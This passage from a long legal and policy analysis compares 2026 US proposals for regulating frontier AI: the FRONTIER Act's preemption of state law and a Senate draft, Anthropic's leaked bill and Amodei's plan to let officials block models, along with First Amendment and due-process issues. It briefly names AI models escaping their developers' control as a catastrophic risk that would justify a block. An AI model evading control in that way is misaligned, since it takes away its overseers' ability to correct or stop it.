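Narrowing the clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had objected to the breadth of the June ban. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan announced that the group now backs the bill. Support from groups that specialise in auditing is less surprising. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, also welcomed the bill.

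Not every safety group accepts the trade. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers the July bill to the June draft but objects to its preemption of state safeguards and its lack of a route for whistleblowers. Another LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, calls the missing whistleblower rules odd because the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. It jokes that employees could use this channel but "just can't keep their job afterward".

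That claim is overstated for California, whose employee protections would probably survive, but New York's Act has none. The sponsors could restore the June language without upsetting the rest of the bargain. Protecting employees requires no new licensing system, and they may be the first to know that a company has misled its auditors.

### Why Congress has firmer legal ground

Courts would readily accept Congress's basic power to pass the July bill. Frontier developers sell their models across state lines, so Congress can regulate them under the Commerce Clause. A valid federal statute overrides state law by itself, which Trump's December 2025 order could not do.

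The bill also avoids the objection, which critics base on *Murphy v. NCAA*, to a bare ban on state AI laws, because it regulates developers directly and most of its preemption covers the same conduct.

Judges would still have to decide how much state law the clause displaces. California would point to the word "new", and developers would point to the word "enforce". When Congress includes an express preemption clause, the Supreme Court starts with the clause's ordinary meaning and does not presume that state law survives. That approach helps developers, but the sponsors' summary is not part of the law, and many judges would give it little weight.

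The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a developer could challenge the federal duty to publish risk assessments on the same grounds it might use against SB 53. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls displacing state laws a "bold bet" when the federal version might not survive judicial review. That worry is a little overstated for free speech challenges, since a court that struck down the federal duty would probably strike down similar state duties too.

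The bill does not restore state laws if its federal duties fail, so developers could remain shielded from those laws without having to meet the federal mandate. This risk is more serious when the federal duties fail because of a defect that state laws do not share. For example, a court might strike down the Commerce Department's framework rules because officials rushed them, or find a problem with the Under Secretary's appointment. The Constitution lets a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, whose work a superior supervises. The Commerce Secretary probably has enough authority over the Under Secretary, but the bill does not spell out that authority for most of the Under Secretary's decisions. Congress could prevent preemption from outlasting the mandate by making it depend on the federal duties remaining in force.

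### Prospects in Congress

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The bill looks very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when it would expire.

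Democratic majorities will then control the agenda. Trahan will be in the majority on a committee with a new chair, so she should find it easier to get a hearing. The House Democratic Commission's quick rejection of the June draft suggests her party will prefer a floor, which fits her November revision. Congress will also have competing proposals, including the SAFE AI Act and a Senate draft.

A federal floor may be easier to get through committee than to enact. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. He has asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" standard, and a floor would add federal duties while leaving the state ones in place. Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors backed the July bill as a way to get uniform rules, so they have less reason to support a version without them.

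Democrats can wait longer than developers can. If Congress does nothing, SB 53 stays in force, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and other states can add their own. But waiting leaves the country without compulsory assessments of whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. A compromise could keep the July bill's ceiling for the few subjects that federal rules cover, delay it until those rules take effect, and end it after several years unless Congress renews it. Developers would get less certainty than under the July bill, but more than under a floor.

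## Proposals to let the government block a model

Congress has never passed a law that lets the government stop a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create this power as part of a longer set of rules on reports and audits. Three senators were drafting another version in September, a bill written by Anthropic leaked in October, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader plan in November. The SAFE AI Act, so far an outline, and the AI Kill Switch Act would also expressly let the government stop a model.

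The proposals differ most on who has to act first when the evidence is uncertain. If officials can order a model blocked themselves, the developer has to sue to lift the order. If officials need a judge's permission, the developer can go ahead with the model until the judge rules.

### The Senate draft

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, negotiated the draft Senate AI bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The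 draft would also override state AI laws.

The duty of care could be stricter than SB 53, because someone other than the developer would decide how careful the developer had to be.

In mid-September the senators had not published the bill's text or settled how much power the government would have, and they were arguing about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers test their models with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said no other AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

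### Anthropic's bill

In June, Anthropic proposed giving the government legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a developer's global revenue. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. The company then turned these ideas into a draft bill for a few congressional offices, and Politico published the draft on 16 October.

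According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

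These figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a developer must write about. Anthropic's bill uses them to define when the government may step in, and also requires that the risk be imminent. A threshold that works well for documenting risks may be much too high for intervening in an emergency.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order, and a judge in Washington would decide whether to grant it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would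 harm the developer, its users and the public.

The draft's effect on the government's other powers is less clear. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says it does not replace export controls or other national security powers. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Stanciuc and Cimino are both right, those officials could not suspend a model outright but could still forbid foreigners to use it. In June, such a ban made two models unavailable to all users.

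### Amodei's November plan

Amodei's plan goes much further than his company's bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as an "early outline" of legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build better ones, and control over the pace of the whole field. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

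The Senate draft, as reported, covers only the release of a model, so it could not have prevented the Hugging Face hack. Giving the government power over training would close that gap, but a regulator would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do, usually with weaker evidence than tests of a finished model would provide.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

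| | Senate draft, September | Anthropic's bill, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The government | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The government |
| Evidence needed | A finding that the model is unsafe; details under negotiation | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | No statutory wording yet |
| What it can stop | Release | Release or use | Training; use of a much stronger model to build the next |
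| Role of the courts | Developer can challenge the decision | Government must win before anything stops | No statutory wording yet |
| State law | Overridden | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; child safety and civil rights laws survive | Mostly free to be stricter |

### A disputed hazard one week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027. At noon on Monday 22 February, outside testers finish their assessment and conclude that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. They got this result with some safeguards switched off. The developer replies that the finished product refuses such requests and that the steps are already in published papers.

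According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's bill would require testers to tell Commerce about a risk within 72 hours of the end of their assessment, but only if the risk is "imminent". If the assessment ended at noon on Monday 22 February, they would have until noon on Thursday 25 February. Testers who considered the danger severe but uncertain might decide they had nothing to report.

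If they did report it, Commerce would have to prepare its own case and find a judge before Monday. A petition is only a request, so the developer could release the model on schedule unless the judge acted first. Under ordinary federal court rules, a judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An order issued on Friday 26 February would last until 12 March.

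The judge might well refuse to issue the order. Commerce would have to show that a disputed laboratory result amounts to an imminent risk, and the developer would point to lost sales and disappointed users. Commerce could cite *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), where the Supreme Court read "imminent" in a hazardous waste law to cover a present threat whose effects might come later. A model that anyone could misuse once it was released would fit that reading. But if the judge found both sides equally convincing, Commerce would probably lose, because the party asking for an order normally has to prove its case.

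The Senate draft could be much faster, since officials could block the model on the day they learned of the hazard. That day would depend on who tested the model, which is in dispute. Government testers would know on 22 February. Private testers might tell only the developer, and the reported terms do not mention a duty to pass the warning on. Once officials blocked the model, it would stay off the market unless a court suspended their order. If officials did nothing and the developer released the model despite the testers' warning, that warning would be strong evidence that the developer had breached its duty of care.

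Amodei's embedded evaluators might have found the problem during training, when there was time to repeat the experiment with the safeguards on. His proposed 60-to-90-day wait would not by itself delay the release, because it applies to using a model to build its successor. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order without going to court first.

Disputed evidence can justify a short delay without justifying a long one. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the developer and its users $100 million, and would prevent $10 billion in damage from the virus if the testers are right. The delay is then worth its cost if the chance that they are right exceeds 1%. A permanent ban costs far more and should need much better evidence. A law that requires the same strong proof for both will tend to allow releases that a few more days of testing would have stopped.

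### Whether the First Amendment protects a model

A developer fighting an order to block its model would probably argue that the order restricts speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which researchers write and read, but not its weights. It probably also protects text that people produce with a model's help, although the model has no speech rights of its own.

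The best-known precedent concerns an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish. The government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the licensing rules were unconstitutional as applied to source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they decided. Mark and Scher therefore treat the question as open. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's code, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks.

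Whether a model's outputs are protected speech is a harder question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's words are speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. An order blocking a popular model would affect that right for millions of people. Such an order could still be lawful. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law that could shut down TikTok in the United States affected speech, and unanimously upheld it because Congress had a national security reason unrelated to what anyone said on the app.

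A court may therefore ask for a stronger justification when officials block a model because of information it provides, such as how to make a virus, than when they block it because of what it does, such as breaking into computers or evading its developer's control. Officials could probably give that justification for blocking detailed weapons instructions, but not for blocking answers that merely embarrass the government.

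### Approval before release as a prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance rather than punishing it afterward. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a bill to license advanced AI. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". The Cato Institute has since cited the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in discussing how AI rules can harm free expression.

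Duffield's conclusion was too sweeping. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, such as an order forbidding scientists to publish AI research, from administrative ones, such as a licensing scheme with clear rules. The government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to defend a classic restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept administrative restraints on model releases if the procedure is fair.

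The Supreme Court set out a fair procedure for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor may hold up a film only briefly before a court considers it, the court must decide promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment. Later cases relaxed these requirements for licences that don't depend on content.

Anthropic's bill would easily meet the *Freedman* standard, because the government could not block a model until it had won in court. If a court treated the model as speech, the Senate draft might not meet the standard, because officials would block the model first and the developer would have to sue. Congress could still let officials act quickly, with less legal risk, if their orders lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended them. If courts decide that models are ordinary products, Congress could safely allow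 longer orders.

Blocking a training run raises a weaker free speech claim than blocking a release, because training communicates nothing to the public. The power to block training may therefore be the part of Amodei's plan that is safest in court, even though it intrudes furthest into a company's work. A rule that stopped researchers from publishing a faster training method would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

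### Delegation, due process and deference

The Constitution also requires Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to guide their use of the power, but the Supreme Court has been generous about what counts as one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a broad power to charge telephone companies for a fund that subsidises service. A power to block "unsafe" models would probably pass too, particularly if the statute named the catastrophic risks it was meant to prevent. The SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to meet the same requirement.

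Mark and Scher see more danger in having no new statute, because courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. All these proposals would supply that authority. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, which is a reason to write the emergency procedure into the statute.

Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes its property, but in an emergency the government can sometimes act first. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a hearing, because the owner could sue for damages if the inspectors were wrong. A temporary block on a model destroys nothing, so it should be easier to defend, as long as the developer soon learns the reasons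 and gets a hearing. Mark and Scher advise Congress to define what right a developer has to build or release a model, and when that right begins, so that courts know what officials are taking away.

The standard of judicial review could then decide the outcome. Since 2024 judges have interpreted federal statutes without deferring to agencies, but they still usually defer on technical facts. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In the virus example, a deferential judge would uphold a block if Commerce had reasonable evidence and explained its decision, even if the judge would have decided differently. Anthropic's bill would remove that deference, so a block based on the same disputed test result might be upheld under the Senate draft but struck down under Anthropic's bill.

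Cimino says Anthropic wants a court to act quickly, as it can over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replies that the workplace law is tougher than Anthropic's bill, because the Labor Secretary can get a restraining order without notifying the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz wants officials to take a model down first and argue the case afterwards, since some AI accidents may be irreversible. That is reasonable for a few days, but the June export order shows why the case has to be argued soon afterwards, because Anthropic's models were available again before any court had ruled.

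### Small and open-weight developers

Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta as meeting those thresholds. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the framework would cover a laboratory that spends billions on AI research but sells nothing. It would not cover a start-up that could barely afford one such training run.

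A block would still affect small companies that build products on a frontier model. If a later law lowered the thresholds, start-ups would have more to gain than Google from a rule that makes the government go to court first, because a start-up may not be able to pay for a lawsuit while its only product is off the market.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for every proposal. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, an order must come before release to do much good. Anthropic's bill is badly suited to pre-release orders. It requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it, as Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, points out.

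For this reason, officials could fairly demand more testing before an open release, though this would give closed developers an advantage. An American order would also do little about Chinese open models. The government could forbid American companies to host them, but people could still run their own copies.

### Regulatory capture and the charge of weakness

Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The AI Daily Brief reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a similar complaint in July, when employees of AI companies asked the government to help pace AI development. Critics of the industry are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

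The thresholds are the best answer to Sacks, because they put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals. A speed limit would also constrain the leading company before the ones behind it. But a speed limit could still protect Anthropic if it kept companies in their present order, or if a challenger reached the thresholds just as its spending began to pay off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had long argued for regulation, even when people accused it of regulatory capture. That shows consistency, but it doesn't prove that the rules wouldn't harm competition.

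Terry (2026), in the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. That description is too broad, because Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the earlier essay.

Safety advocates had nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was using the leaked bill to protect itself from the government. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim also reports that the bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic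 risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

Calvin seems to be right, at least for suits under state law. Cimino says the bill preserves state liability law, so victims could still claim damages. But they could do so only after the harm that a blocking power is meant to prevent. Hashim does credit the bill with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and automated AI research.

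Anthropic had reason to fear unchecked officials. Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the export letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and the Pentagon was already trying to exclude the company. Hashim thinks this treatment explains the bill. A company treated this way would want an independent judge between itself and the Commerce Secretary. But the treatment doesn't explain why Anthropic would want unlicensed evaluators, since they do nothing to restrain an abusive official.

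Cimino replied that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. He promised to rewrite the language on state law to leave states a larger role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its models. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. In December Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

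The bill's text supports the advocates' charge better than the November plan supports Sacks's charge. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to burden its competitors, it would have had little reason to write a blocking power that officials would struggle to use. But a company can influence legislation without trying to keep out rivals. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk.
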